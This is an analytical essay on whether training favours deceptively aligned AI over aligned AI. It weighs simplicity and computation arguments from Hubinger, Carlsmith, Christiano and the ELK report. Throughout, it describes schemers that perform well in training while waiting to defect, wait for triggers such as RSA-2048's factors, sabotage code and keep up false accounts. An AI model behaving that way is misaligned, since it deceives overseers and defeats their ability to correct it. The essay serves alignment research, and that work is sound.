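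Suppose, using invented numbers, that defining what the developers want takes 5,000 bits from scratch, but pointing to it takes 30 bits once the world model contains it. Suppose also that the simplest long-term goal takes 20 bits to define from scratch and 10 to point to. The world model then reduces the difference in complexity between the two goals from 4,980 bits to 20.

| Where the developers' goal is represented | Aligned policy | Deceptive policy | Shorter policy |
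|---|---|---|---|
| In both world models | 30 | 10 | Deceptive, by 20 bits |
| In the aligned policy's goal and the deceptive policy's world model | 5,000 | 5,000 + 10 | Aligned, by 10 bits |
| In neither world model | 5,000 | 20 | Deceptive, by 4,980 bits |

RobertKirk's original objection concerns the first two rows, while Hubinger's reply concerns the third. The reply therefore doesn't refute the objection for networks whose world models represent the developers' goal.

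Even in the third row, the 5,000 bits may be too many. Both policies have to locate themselves in the physical world to act. Once an aligned policy has done that, it might be able to refer briefly to "whatever the process that adjusts this network rewards". Hubinger would presumably answer that sufficiently varied training separates the reward signal from what the developers want, so this reference would sometimes give the wrong result. Neither side has tried to estimate how long an adequate reference would be.

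The larger problem is that existing networks don't have compact world models. Carlsmith points out in *Simplicity arguments*, a section of his 2023 report on scheming, that language models such as GPT-4 seem able to represent a very large number of complex human concepts, plausibly including honesty, helpfulness and reward. Any practical network would need to store such concepts, because deriving human wishes from physics would require simulating human beings, and a network's size limits how much it can compute on an input. Storing the conclusions takes more bits but far less computation. The third row describes what a simplicity prior would select if there were almost no limit on computation.

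In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects future models to combine a detailed world model with the ability to plan in it, at run time, towards many different goals. Hubinger's reply depends on this planning ability but not on a detailed world model. In a model with both, a deceptive policy could still work out at run time that it should please its developers, but it would use concepts that an aligned policy could point to.

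In an intermediate case, a network might store thousands of facts about what its developers reward without having any single representation of what they want. It could answer questions about their wishes by reasoning from these facts, but a goal would have to specify how to combine them. Specifying the aligned policy's goal would take between 30 and 5,000 bits, depending on how much the network had already combined the facts for other purposes.

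### Carlsmith's estimates

Carlsmith begins with the cost of representing a concept from scratch. Suppose that a trillion-parameter model devotes at most 1 per cent of its capacity to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 of them. Then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^4} = 10^6,$$

so honesty takes at most about a million parameters. If the simplest goal that could motivate scheming takes a single parameter, the deceptive policy saves at most 999,999 by not having honesty as its goal. That is about a millionth of the model's capacity.

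Carlsmith considers the estimate conservative and notes that Webster's unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. With that many concepts, the figure drops to 20,000 parameters per concept. But this is an average, and honesty could require more.

This estimate makes a million parameters look small by comparing them with the whole network, but it doesn't reduce the absolute difference in complexity. Under a simplicity prior, at one bit per parameter, saving a million bits would make the deceptive policy vastly more probable than the aligned one, however large the network.

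Carlsmith's second step is to subtract the complexity that both models share. A schemer has to understand honesty, helpfulness and reward just as well as an aligned model does, so both need the million parameters. This leaves only the complexity added by making a concept the goal once the network has it. For an upper limit, Carlsmith supposes that the world model contains $2^{50}$ concepts, about a quadrillion, any of which could become a goal. A different string of 50 bits can label each one, so an efficient labelling needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the simplest goal of a non-scheming model has a label of average length, a schemer's goal can be at most 50 bits simpler.

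A quadrillion concepts is a generous estimate. It is about a thousand times the number of parameters in the network, so most of the concepts would have to be combinations of others. The assumption that the aligned goal has a label of about average length is more doubtful. If the goal is an unusually intricate combination, like the six weighted concepts above, its label could be much longer.

Carlsmith then compares these 50 bits with the whole network, which makes them look small. Hubinger counts "bits underwater" by subtraction alone, so the size of the network doesn't affect the result. On his scale, 50 bits is more than he thinks ensembling might supply, but far less than the 10,000 bits that would call for a new kind of training.

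### Whether complex concepts are harder to point to

A pointer to a complicated concept doesn't have to be longer than a pointer to a simple one. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Representing wabi-sabi may take more parameters than representing pleasure, but once a network represents both, "go for that" seems equally short whichever concept "that" refers to.

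If so, Hubinger's claim that the gap grows with the complexity of the developers' goal is doubtful. An aligned goal written out in full gets longer as the developers ask for more, but a pointer gets longer only if there are more concepts to choose among, and doubling their number adds just one bit.

One could defend the claim by supposing that a network stores its concepts in something like a database, with the simplest first. In Carlsmith's example, pleasure takes 23 parameters to represent and is at location 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 and is at location 125,355. The first location takes 4 bits to write and the second takes 17, so pointing to a concept more than 400 times as large takes only 13 more bits. Carlsmith adds that someone would still have to explain why networks would store concepts this way.

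Carlsmith thinks a better argument leaves the complexity of concepts aside. An aligned policy has to point to one particular goal, or to one of a few, whereas a great many goals could motivate scheming. Suppose a model's concepts are stored in a database, with what the developers want at location 12,634 and reward at 35,364. If at least one goal that would motivate scheming is among the first hundred entries, pointing to it takes at most 7 binary digits, compared with 14 for the developers' goal and 16 for reward. Carlsmith does not rely on the database picture, and the point holds as long as some concepts take fewer parameters than others to turn into goals.

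A rough calculation shows how much the wider choice could be worth. Scatter $N_A$ suitable aligned goals and $N_D$ suitable deceptive goals at random over the same list of locations. The lowest location in each group is roughly the length of the list divided by the number of goals in the group, so the saving is about

$$\log_2 \frac{N_D}{N_A}$$

bits. A million deceptive goals for every aligned one gives deception an advantage of about 20 bits. If nearly every one of the $2^{50}$ concepts could motivate scheming and only one would make an aligned goal, the advantage approaches the full 50.

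Hubinger's counting argument depends on the same ratio. If every pointer has the same length, having a million times as many goals makes the deceptive class a million times as probable, which is again a 20-bit advantage. Adding the two advantages would count the same thing twice, since the pointer is shorter only because there are more goals to choose from.

The calculation fails if the locations aren't random, and training gives some reason to think they aren't. A network trained to collect coins uses its concept of coins all the time, so that concept might be easier to turn into a goal. Carlsmith notes that this would make what the developers want, and reward, easier to pursue as well. Some goals that lead to scheming could still be simpler, but the aligned goal would no longer be a random draw from the list.

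### The goals the argument predicts

The simplicity argument also implies that if training selects strongly for simple goals, and its route makes no difference, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal. In Carlsmith's hypothetical example, that goal is maximizing hydrogen, so a network trained only to collect gold coins should end up pursuing hydrogen even if hydrogen never came up in training. He is sceptical of this prediction. In most accounts of scheming, the model's goal has some connection to its training, such as getting gold things for all time.

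An advocate could defend the connection by arguing that concepts used in training are simpler to turn into goals, but that helps the aligned policy too. The advocate could instead concede that the path training takes affects the result, but then comparing finished policies is not enough to predict it.

Strong selection for simple goals also conflicts with a common explanation of why schemers cooperate, which is that a schemer scores well so that training won't change its goal. If training keeps simplifying the goal despite perfect scores, a model whose goal isn't yet the simplest possible will lose that goal anyway, so it lacks this reason to cooperate. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that such a model might still cooperate because it reasons about what kind of model it should be, given some chance that it is the one training favours. Carlsmith doubts that a model would see any such chance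 if it could tell that its goal wasn't the simplest possible.

It is also unclear why training would prefer simple goals. One common explanation for a simplicity bias is that patterns in the real world tend to be simple, so a learner that prefers simple hypotheses makes better predictions. Carlsmith observes that this explains a preference for simple beliefs better than a preference for simple goals. Unless some goals are objectively correct, a simpler goal doesn't improve a network's predictions. Training could therefore favor simple world models without favoring simple goals as strongly, and Hubinger's argument subtracts the world model from the comparison.

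### When the intended goal is simple

Hubinger's conclusion depends on the developers wanting something complex. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a case where their goal is simple. Before developers turn a language model into an assistant, they train it to predict the next piece of text. Doing this well requires vast knowledge of the world, but the goal adds very little complexity beyond that knowledge.

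The paper measures a goal's complexity given a good world model, because aligned and deceptive models both need one. This is the conditional measure that RobertKirk's objection required. By that measure, the authors expect the goal of minimizing prediction error to be about as simple as the simplest long-term goal. An internally aligned predictor may therefore incur no complexity penalty for being aligned.

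They do not extend this to a goal such as satisfying human preferences. Even with a perfect world model, they argue, an internally aligned policy would have to specify how to derive what people prefer from basic facts about the world. A corrigibly aligned policy would need less, but could still need many bits to locate human preferences in the world model. Their argument assumes that the world model consists mostly of basic facts. If it already contains a usable concept of what people prefer, aligned and deceptive policies share much of that complexity.

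Carlsmith asks why predicting the next piece of text should be much simpler than getting reward on the current episode, since neither seems to need much beyond a world model. If getting reward is equally simple, the simplicity argument would give schemers little advantage over models that seek reward. Such models can also be misaligned, but they do not necessarily play along in training to serve a later goal.

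The prediction goal is somewhat more complex than it first appears. Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictor as tracking a "camera", meaning whatever turns the state of the world into the data the model has to predict. For a language model, the camera might be the text that appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. The model also needs a way to extend this to new cases, such as a future in which nobody collects the data. The simplest solution might be to consider every process that could have produced the data, but they want to avoid this because the model could infer that its data came from a simulation. Ruling out simulated cameras takes additional bits.

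A deceptive model could avoid those bits by working out at run time which extension of the camera would gain it the most power. But it needs its own camera to tell how well it is achieving its goal. A model that wants paperclips, for example, has to specify what counts as a paperclip in any possible state of the world. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the comparison depends mainly on which camera is simpler, and suggest that developers collect their data as straightforwardly as possible.

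The paper also includes an amortization argument that favours deception. Predicting text means predicting the people who write it, and people make long-term plans. A good predictor should therefore contain machinery for long-term planning, even if it never uses it to pursue a goal of its own. The paper suggests that training could repurpose this machinery for deception relatively easily, especially once developers start fine-tuning the model with reinforcement learning. Aligned and deceptive models would then both contain the planning machinery, and deception would add only a long-term goal and its connection to that machinery.

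Hubinger's forecasts in the comments on his talk fit this difference between prediction and other goals. He put the chance of deceptively aligned models at about 80 per cent if reinforcement learning in complex environments were the first route to transformative AI, and at about 30 per cent if language modelling were. He said these numbers were off the top of his head. Developers now train language models to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning, so neither scenario matches current practice very well.

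### Whether the other two parts are really the same

Nearly all the arguments so far rely on the assumption that aligned and deceptive policies have the same world model and optimization procedure. RobertKirk also questioned this, because an aligned policy might not need to plan as far ahead as a deceptive one, particularly early in training.

Some short-term goals are also hard to extend into long-term ones. RobertKirk's example is a habit of wrapping up work near the end of a task to present it to a person. The habit is useful only at a certain point in an episode, and it isn't clear what pursuing it over decades would mean. Hubinger's examples of long-term goals, such as collecting coins forever, come from short-term goals that extend naturally.

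How much this matters depends on the task. If developers want a model to run a company for years, an aligned policy needs the foresight too, so it adds complexity to both policies. If they want the model to answer single questions, foresight may add complexity only to the deceptive one. Carlsmith finds it especially plausible that a schemer's reasoning would take extra parameters in a network whose goal is not neatly separated from the rest. Anything over 50 bits of extra complexity would outweigh the largest saving in his estimate. But a planner that already handles many kinds of strategic problem might need nothing extra.

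The argument also assumes that the two policies score equally well, but Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that in realistic training, a deceptively aligned model can get lower loss than an aligned one by exploiting flaws in how the developers specified their objective. For instance, if graders reward confident answers even when the answers are wrong, a model that does what the developers really want will sometimes lose points.

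Small differences in score could easily outweigh the differences in description length. If training weighs evidence as Bayesian updating does, an advantage of a thousandth of a bit per example adds up to 1,000 bits over a million examples, which is twenty times Carlsmith's upper limit on the difference a shorter pointer makes. Training would then favor the deceptive policy because it fits the data better, whether or not it is simpler. But a model whose only goal was a high score would exploit the same flaws, so this advantage over aligned policies is not specific to deception.

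That kind of model is prominent in more recent comparisons. Redwood Research distinguishes fitness-seekers from schemers. Fitness-seekers want influence over how the AI behaves in deployment, or a close cause of that influence, such as reward. Schemers want something that such influence would bring about. RobertKirk's objection applies here almost unchanged. A schemer has to understand what gives it influence, because it pursues influence as a means. A fitness-seeker can use that same concept as its goal, so it does not have to represent the concept a second time.

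Schemers still have a larger choice of goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* includes the claim that there are, in some sense, vastly more schemers than fitness-seekers, and refers to Carlsmith for details. A commenter objected that a counting argument is valid only if it is grounded in the actual prior of neural networks. The pointer calculation shows why, since a million extra goals are worth 20 bits only if the network could adopt each of them about as easily as the goals it was trained on.

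Another commenter, looking back at *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, thought the analysis needed updating because AI now seems likely to start from a distorted version of human tendencies, learned from internet text, which later training modifies. On that view, the comparison depends on how much training must change the goals and habits a network already has. An assistant that has learned a goal of being helpful from millions of documents might need very few changes to become aligned, and one that has absorbed many stories about scheming machines might need equally few to become deceptive.

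## The proposal to make honest answers pay for their own complexity

Hubinger's simplicity argument compares policies with different goals, but a similar comparison applies to two ways of answering questions, even when neither policy has a hidden goal. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a simple plan for getting an AI to report what it knows. Developers train a network on questions that people can answer reliably and hope that it will also answer harder questions honestly. But training could produce a network that predicts what a person would say, since this gets the same score on every question people get right. Christiano worked through how many bits each network might need and proposed a training scheme to cancel the honest network's disadvantage.

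In his example, a network is given several days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. The **intended model** translates the question into its world model, finds the answer there and translates it back into words. The **instrumental model** has a similar world model, but uses it to predict how the people producing the training data would answer. Suppose the network predicts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, and that those people would not notice. The intended model reports the blackmail, while the instrumental model answers as if nothing were wrong.

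Christiano considers this closely related to deceptive alignment, but often has in mind models that game the training objective for its own sake, with no plan to gain influence later. The comparison is therefore between honest and dishonest answering, and conclusions about it don't automatically apply to aligned and scheming policies. However, the complexity is counted in much the same way, and Christiano gives a number for every step.

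### Why predicting a person looks cheaper

Christiano supposes that the world model takes $N$ bits to specify, where $N$ is about a trillion. Each network also has a head, the final part that turns the contents of the world model into an answer. The intended head takes 10,000 bits and the instrumental head 1,000. These figures are illustrative. The totals are

$$\text{intended} = N + 10{,}000, \qquad \text{instrumental} = N + 1{,}000.$$

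The trillion bits cancel, leaving the intended model 9,000 bits longer. Under a simplicity prior, the instrumental model is $2^{9000}$ times as probable.

The instrumental head is short because it only has to point to what people would enter in the training data. A world model that can predict people already captures how they use words, so the head needs no language rules of its own. The intended model also specifies people, but its head needs separate rules for putting facts into words. Those rules are long because natural language has a great deal of detail that is hard to compress.

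Described this way, the 10,000 bits look like the double counting that RobertKirk objected to in Hubinger's argument. If the world model already contains the meanings of words, an honest head should be able to use them and need far fewer bits. Hubinger, who worked with Christiano on the proposal, considers this reply in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) and finds it very plausible, but he gives two cases where it could fail. The world model might represent people neuron by neuron, which would be enough to predict what they say but would make it hard to work out what "blackmail" means. Or it might contain a recognisable procedure for getting from facts to words, including the mistakes people make. The simplest way to reuse that procedure would be to keep the mistakes, so the supposedly honest head would say whatever a person would say.

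### Specifying language before people

Christiano proposes specifying language first, then using it to help specify people. The network has both heads, attached to a single world model, and a two-stage process sets its parameters. The first stage specifies the two heads and about half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. The second stage specifies the rest, on the condition that the two heads agree on every question in a training set.

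One can picture the second stage as drawing the missing parameters at random, discarding them if the heads disagree, and repeating until they agree. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters from the two stages, any $\theta_2$ that makes the heads agree has probability

$$P(\theta_2 \mid \theta_1, \text{agree}) = \frac{P(\theta_2 \mid \theta_1)}{P(\text{agree} \mid \theta_1)}.$$

The condition saves $-\log_2 P(\text{agree} \mid \theta_1)$ bits. For example, if there are eight equally likely ways to complete the network and only one makes the heads agree, finding that completion takes three bits in an ordinary draw. It takes none under this procedure, which discards every other completion. The parameters that set up the condition still count toward the network's complexity, but the bits needed to satisfy it do not.

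The first stage takes $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits, since it includes both heads. Without the condition, the second stage would take another $N/2$, for a total of $N + 11{,}000$, which is more than either of the original models takes.

But very few completions make the heads agree. The instrumental head gives the simulated person's answer and the intended head gives the true one, so on a varied set of questions they agree only if the simulated person uses language correctly. The first stage left open how people talk. A random draw from a simplicity prior has a chance of $2^{-10{,}000}$ of producing the intended head, and Christiano assumes that a randomly completed person is equally unlikely to use language correctly. The condition then saves 10,000 bits:

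$$\left(\frac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\right) + \left(\frac{N}{2} - 10{,}000\right) = N + 1{,}000.$$

This equals the instrumental model's total. The network uses 10,000 bits for language in the first stage, but the second stage needs 10,000 fewer because the description of people no longer has to include how they use words.

A commenter thought the saving should be only 9,000 bits, because the instrumental head's 1,000 bits had to be subtracted. That would leave the two-headed network at a 1,000-bit disadvantage. Christiano replied that the 1,000 bits measure how hard it is to look up what a person says, which is unrelated to how often a randomly drawn person would answer correctly.

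The scheme can save at most about as many bits as it takes to specify the intended head. The heads always agree if one copies the other, and Christiano suspects that gradient descent could achieve this, for instance by building a copy of the intended head into the simulated person, even if the scheme stopped the second stage from altering the intended head. The copy would take about 10,000 bits, so the chance of agreement can't fall much below $2^{-10{,}000}$. The scheme can therefore remove the bias towards the instrumental model but cannot create one towards the intended model.

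To create an advantage, Christiano adds a second, more complex way of labelling the data. In the simple process, a person at the scene answers the questions. The complex process uses camera footage, many witnesses and other AI systems, and it catches some of the simple process's mistakes. The heads have to agree only on a small dataset where the simple process is right, but the head that developers will use must also fit a larger dataset that includes the corrected mistakes. Suppose predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits and predicting the complex one takes 2,000.

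| Head that developers use | Other head | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Predicts the simple process | $N + 11{,}000 - 10{,}000 = N + 1{,}000$ |
| Intended | Predicts the complex process | $N + 12{,}000 - 10{,}000 = N + 2{,}000$ |
| Predicts the complex process | Intended | $N + 12{,}000 - 10{,}000 = N + 2{,}000$ |
| Predicts the complex process | The same | $N + 2{,}000$ |
| Predicts the complex process | Predicts the simple process | At least $N + 2{,}000$, less whatever agreement saves |
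| Predicts the simple process | Any | Does not fit the larger dataset |

The honest combination in the first row beats the next three rows by 1,000 bits. It also beats the fifth row if agreement between the two labelling processes saves less than 1,000 bits. Christiano thinks this is plausible because the two processes would normally give the same answers anyway, but he concedes that the calculation depends on heroic assumptions.

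### Which side pays for language

Write $H$ for the description of people and $L$ for the description of language. Leaving out the constants, and conditioning on shortest programs as before, the chain rule gives

$$K(H) + K(L \mid H) = K(L) + K(H \mid L).$$

Suppose people take 100,000 bits to describe and language takes 10,000, and that a full description of people determines how they use language. Describing people first takes 100,000 bits, and language then adds nothing. Describing language first takes 10,000 bits, and people then add 90,000, so the total is 100,000 either way. It rises to 110,000 only if neither description uses the other, as in the original intended model.

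Therefore, whether language counts as an extra that adds a lot of complexity or as part of what both models share depends on what one specifies first. The same applies to any component that overlaps with the shared part, such as the aligned policy's goal in Hubinger's argument.

The equation assumes unlimited computation. Hubinger notes that it can fail when one component is a one-way function of the other, meaning one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The neuron-by-neuron model of a person might be an example, since working out the meanings of words from the neurons could take far more computation than a network has. A separate description of language would then be the only practical option, even though the world model would already contain the information.

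The scheme also needs a special training process because of computation. A simplicity prior could in principle make the same saving with a single program that contains the first-stage parameters and an instruction to fill in the rest so that the heads agree. This program would be short, but it would have to solve a very hard search problem every time it ran. Christiano wants to do that search during training, so that the finished network doesn't have to repeat it.

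### What the scheme needs in order to work

The proposal requires the training answers to be correct. If people sometimes make mistakes, the instrumental model reproduces them, and with enough data its better fit outweighs any difference in complexity. Christiano's example is a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses a hidden one. The error favours the instrumental model only if the network knows about the hidden chair and can predict that the person will miss it. Christiano suggests asking people to compare pairs of answers and using only the comparisons they are confident about. He hopes that people could also question the network about a suspicious case and recognise a plausible account of how they went wrong.

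The questions also have to be varied enough that hardly any simulated person with faulty language could answer them all. Suppose they cover so little of the language that one completion in $2^{6{,}000}$ passes. The condition then saves only 6,000 bits, so the two-headed network takes $N + 5{,}000$ bits, and the instrumental model again takes 4,000 fewer.

Correctness and variety can conflict. A commenter on Hubinger's follow-up pointed out that people can be very confident about how many chairs are in a room but less confident about how to design one. An open question has many true answers, and choosing a useful one depends on what the person asking cares about. The commenter suspected that a network that chose well would be doing something close to predicting people, which would make the two models less distinct. Christiano replied that developers could first elicit the network's beliefs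 on closed questions, then use them in a debate about which answer to an open question is better. The commenter doubted that this solved the problem, because the network judging the debate could also be predicting human judgments.

The 10,000-bit saving also depends on Christiano's assumption that a random completion of the world model is no more likely to produce correct language than a random draw from the simplicity prior. If it were much more likely, agreement would be less surprising and would save fewer bits. With a chance of $2^{-3{,}000}$, for example, the two-headed network would take $N + 8{,}000$ bits. Christiano gives a deliberately silly case in which the world model simulates physics from the Big Bang until creatures with language take over. Such creatures would probably use language sensibly, since that is how they came to dominate, so much of language would take almost no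 extra bits to specify.

Finally, the training has to be feasible to run. The objective depends on what fraction of all possible completions would make the heads agree, and computing this directly means running one optimization inside every step of another. Christiano was fairly optimistic about avoiding this, because the best completion should change only slowly as the first-stage parameters change. Training could therefore alternate between small updates to those parameters and small updates to the completion, much like the training of generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete. He also considered applying the idea to the individual steps of gradient descent, so that the condition would help compress each update and training would avoid averaging over all possible networks. He had no working code for either version.

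### How other models can exploit the same saving

Shortly after making the proposal, Christiano wrote that he didn't think it had succeeded, though he remained reasonably optimistic that some approach would. In a follow-up, Hubinger looks for models that would defeat it. He restates the scheme so that one head answers questions and the other checks a condition. The first-stage parameters can then impose any condition on the second stage, and this adds only the complexity of describing the condition. An instrumental model can therefore benefit from the scheme too.

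For example, an instrumental model could leave its whole world model to the second stage and require only that the world model be logically consistent. Since most random world models are inconsistent, this could save many bits. The intended model can also require consistency, in addition to agreement between its heads, but the savings from these two requirements may overlap. Suppose consistency saves either model a million bits, but also determines 2,000 of the 10,000 bits about language. Agreement between the heads then saves the intended model only another 8,000 bits, so it ends up 2,000 bits longer than the instrumental model. Hubinger calls this the composition problem.

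In a related attack, the instrumental model could require its world model to predict the second half of every training input from the first half. This condition might be strong enough to determine most of the world model, including natural language, in which case agreement between the heads would not reduce complexity any further. Hubinger thought this was probably the most serious flaw in the original proposal, because it lets information about the data into what is supposed to be a prior.

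The obvious repair is to check the condition on all possible inputs instead of only those in the dataset. But people will misunderstand some of these inputs, so the heads should have to agree only where the simulated person ought to understand the question. If the test for understanding is only whether the person gives the right answer, every disagreement becomes an exception and the condition is trivial. A better test takes extra bits and still has to refer to the simulated person. The second stage could therefore supply a person who understands nothing, so that the heads would never have to agree. The condition would then be easy to satisfy and would save almost no bits. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it essentially fatal to the repaired version, unless developers can find a simple way to pick out basic questions without referring to the person.

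The second stage could also simplify the world. Working out what people would do if they lived for a million years might take many bits, and no training example covers it. Simulating a person who would never choose to live that long avoids the problem and makes agreement easier. Christiano had suggested blocking this by treating the intended head's answers as fixed during training, so that training could reach agreement only by changing the simulated person's answers. Hubinger constructs a prior with a similar effect, but it gives the intended model only a factor-of-two advantage over such simplifications.

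Another problem is deciding which parameters belong in which stage. Christiano's calculation puts the language in one stage and the people in the other, but specifying that split may itself take bits. If the prior penalises the square of each parameter's change from its starting value, splitting every change equally between the stages minimises the total penalty, but mixes the two sets of parameters together. Hubinger thinks this might be solvable with networks that can grow as needed and are penalised in proportion to their size.

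These problems show that a saving from shared information can't be credited to one model until we check whether competing models could make the same saving. In the original calculation, the instrumental model gets no benefit from the two-stage process, which is a large part of why the totals are equal. None of the problems shows that honest answering must take more bits.

### Translating what a network knows or simulating a person

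Later in 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, studied a case in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its network includes a predictor, which forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and a reporter, which answers questions about what the predictor knows. One possible reporter, the **direct translator**, converts the predictor's representation of the vault into concepts that people use. Another, the **human simulator**, works out what a person watching the forecast video would believe. If a thief steals the diamond and makes the camera show a fake one, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator says that the diamond is safe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu expected methods that solve this problem to also apply to deceptive alignment, since both problems require a way to prefer an honest policy over another that scores equally well.

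*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* first considers penalising the reporter's complexity. In Christiano's original example, both heads share the world model's model of people, but here the reporter has to build its own. The human simulator must specify everything about how a person reasons, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, so the direct translator now looks simpler.

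This advantage disappears if the predictor is complicated enough. The human simulator's length depends only on how people think, but the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, for example from solid objects to molecules and then to atoms. Christiano and colleagues give a precise example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The people in their example see only coarse counts of live cells and think in terms of objects with simple behaviour, such as one that moves diagonally. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The rules for how the objects behave grow more slowly, so the human simulator is shorter when the objects are large enough.

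Christiano and colleagues chose not to assume that the reporter reuses the predictor's knowledge of people. A method that only prevents such reuse would leave the reporter free to model people by itself, which could still be simpler than translating. They also doubt that sharing this knowledge would favor the honest reporter. Both kinds of reporter describe how people answer questions, so both would help equally to compress the part of the predictor that represents people. The honest reporter would have to offset its extra complexity by helping to compress the rest of the predictor.

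The report also revives the idea that honest answers could offset their own complexity. A direct translator contains a lot of information about its predictor, as a dictionary does about the language it translates. If it tests for a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables match, it gives sensible answers only with predictors in which those variables have the right meaning. Its parameters could therefore do "double duty" by helping to specify the predictor too. A human simulator works with any predictor that produces a video, so it contains much less information about its own. This suggests penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. But a human simulator could store a description of its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other. That description takes few bits if the predictor is simple, as a simulation of physics might be even with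 an enormous number of atoms, because the same laws apply to all of them.

Penalising computation looked more promising to Christiano and colleagues. The predictor has already inferred what is happening in the vault, and the direct translator can reuse those conclusions, while the human simulator has to reason from the video as a person would. This advantage may grow as the predictor becomes more powerful. But if the training questions need only limited human-style reasoning, the human simulator's computation stays roughly constant. With $10^{13}$ variables in the predictor, a direct translator might have to check so many of them to answer a question that simulating a person would be faster. The researchers could not rule out that some training set would be hard enough to make direct translation reliably faster, and left this as an open problem.

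## Whether the reasoning behind deception is paid for once or on every input

A penalty on computation could also work against deceptive policies. The coin-collector that wants stamps has to reason from wanting stamps to collecting coins before it acts, a step that a policy that wants coins doesn't need. How much the penalty counts against the deceptive policy depends on whether it repeats this reasoning on every input or does it once and stores the conclusion.

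### What a deceptive policy has to work out

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning. A deceptive policy has to decide to perform well in training, and it has to check whether it is time to defect. It may also work against its developers in the meantime, for instance by planting flaws in the code it writes, which requires keeping up a false account of what it is doing.

The decision to perform well is the easiest part of deceptive reasoning to store. It depends on the policy's long-term goal and a few predictions, such as that training won't change the goal if the policy scores well, and that the policy will have a chance to pursue it later. None of this changes much from one level of a game to the next. The policy also has to work out what earns a high score in each new task, and it can't do this in advance. But a corrigibly aligned policy has to do the same, so this step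 adds no computation specific to deception.

A deceptive policy has to keep checking for opportunities to defect, because the answer depends on its present situation. Carlsmith compares this to deciding whether to steal in a surveillance state where the police set traps and control much of what you hear. The check takes less computation if the policy settles in advance on a sign to wait for. In an example from Christiano, the sign is the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Developers can't produce the factors to test the policy during training, and the policy can confirm them with one multiplication. But such a clear sign may come too late, after the policy has done a great deal of useful work for its developers, including work that makes a takeover harder. A subtler test would find more opportunities but take more thought on each input, and training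 may penalise a model that gives the task less than its full capacity.

False accounts are the hardest to prepare in advance. An innocent murder suspect can recall what they did that night, but the murderer has to invent details and keep them consistent under questioning. A policy can store the story it has told so far, but each new question needs an answer that fits both the story and the evidence. Only a policy with something to hide has this problem, and one that behaves exactly like an aligned policy until it has a chance to defect has almost nothing to hide. Similarly, a spy on the Manhattan Project could pretend to be loyal more easily than sabotage the work.

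Carlsmith suspects that people who expect all this to be easy are imagining systems far more capable than their overseers, like an adult playing bluff against children. For systems only somewhat better than humans, he finds it plausible that deciding to cooperate is easy. He is less sure that judging when to defect is easy, and even less sure about getting away with sabotage.

### Ten steps out of ten thousand

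To compare this reasoning with the saving from a simpler goal, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. He supposes that deciding to cooperate takes at least ten steps and that the network starts on its task only afterwards. The decision then uses about

$$\frac{10}{10{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

of the computation that could have gone to the task. On his estimate that a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter network, the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. The first percentage is a thousand times the second, and Carlsmith finds it strange to expect the saving in parameters to win. If the saving is only about a hundred parameters, as some of his other estimates suggest, the ratio is ten million to one. The ten steps do not even include checking for opportunities.

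He calls the calculation hazy, and each of its assumptions matters. One is that the task has to wait until the network has decided whether to cooperate. But a network performs many operations in parallel in each layer, so the coin-collector could start planning a route to the coin, which it will nearly always need, while another part of the same layers considers whether to cooperate. If the deliberation takes up 1 per cent of the network's width for ten steps, it causes no delay and uses 0.001 per cent of the total computation, which is only ten times the saving in parameters.

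Memory makes a larger difference. Suppose a model writes 10,000 words of reasoning before it answers, with one pass through the network for each word and up to 10,000 steps in each pass. That makes up to 100 million steps in sequence. Later passes can read the intermediate results of earlier ones, so the model needs to make the decision to deceive only once. The ten steps this takes are then 0.00001 per cent of the total, a tenth of the percentage saved in parameters. Checking for opportunities to deceive benefits less, because anything the model reads along the way could change the result.

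The comparison also treats 1 per cent of a network's computation as worth the same as 1 per cent of its parameters, and other conversions can reverse the result. Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the description length, so doubling the time counts the same as adding one bit. On that measure, 0.1 per cent more time costs

$$\log_2 1.001 \approx 0.0014 \text{ bits},$$

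and a deceptive policy that is even one bit shorter comes out ahead. But if a task has a tight deadline and every step affects the score, ten steps could matter far more than a few bits.

Carlsmith's best guess is still that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal. He adds that both effects could easily be negligible next to those of other choices, such as how much written reasoning developers allow a model or how early they stop training.

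### What happens to a stored conclusion

In a footnote, Carlsmith suggests that a deceptive policy may have to choose between saving time and saving space, because storing the conclusion "do well in training" may take up the same sort of space as storing a goal. In the earlier invented example, a pointer to what the developers want takes 30 bits and a pointer to a simple long-term goal takes 10. A deceptive policy that derives the conclusion each time needs only the 10 bits. If it also stores a 30-bit conclusion, it needs 40, which is 10 more than the aligned policy.

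Storing the conclusion also puts the original goal at risk. Once the stored conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, the long-term goal adds nothing to the score, so training might keep the conclusion and remove the goal. In the example, removing the goal shortens the policy from 40 bits to 30. The resulting policy would no longer be deceptively aligned, because it would do well in training for its own sake. It might not be aligned either, since what training rewards can differ from what the developers intend.

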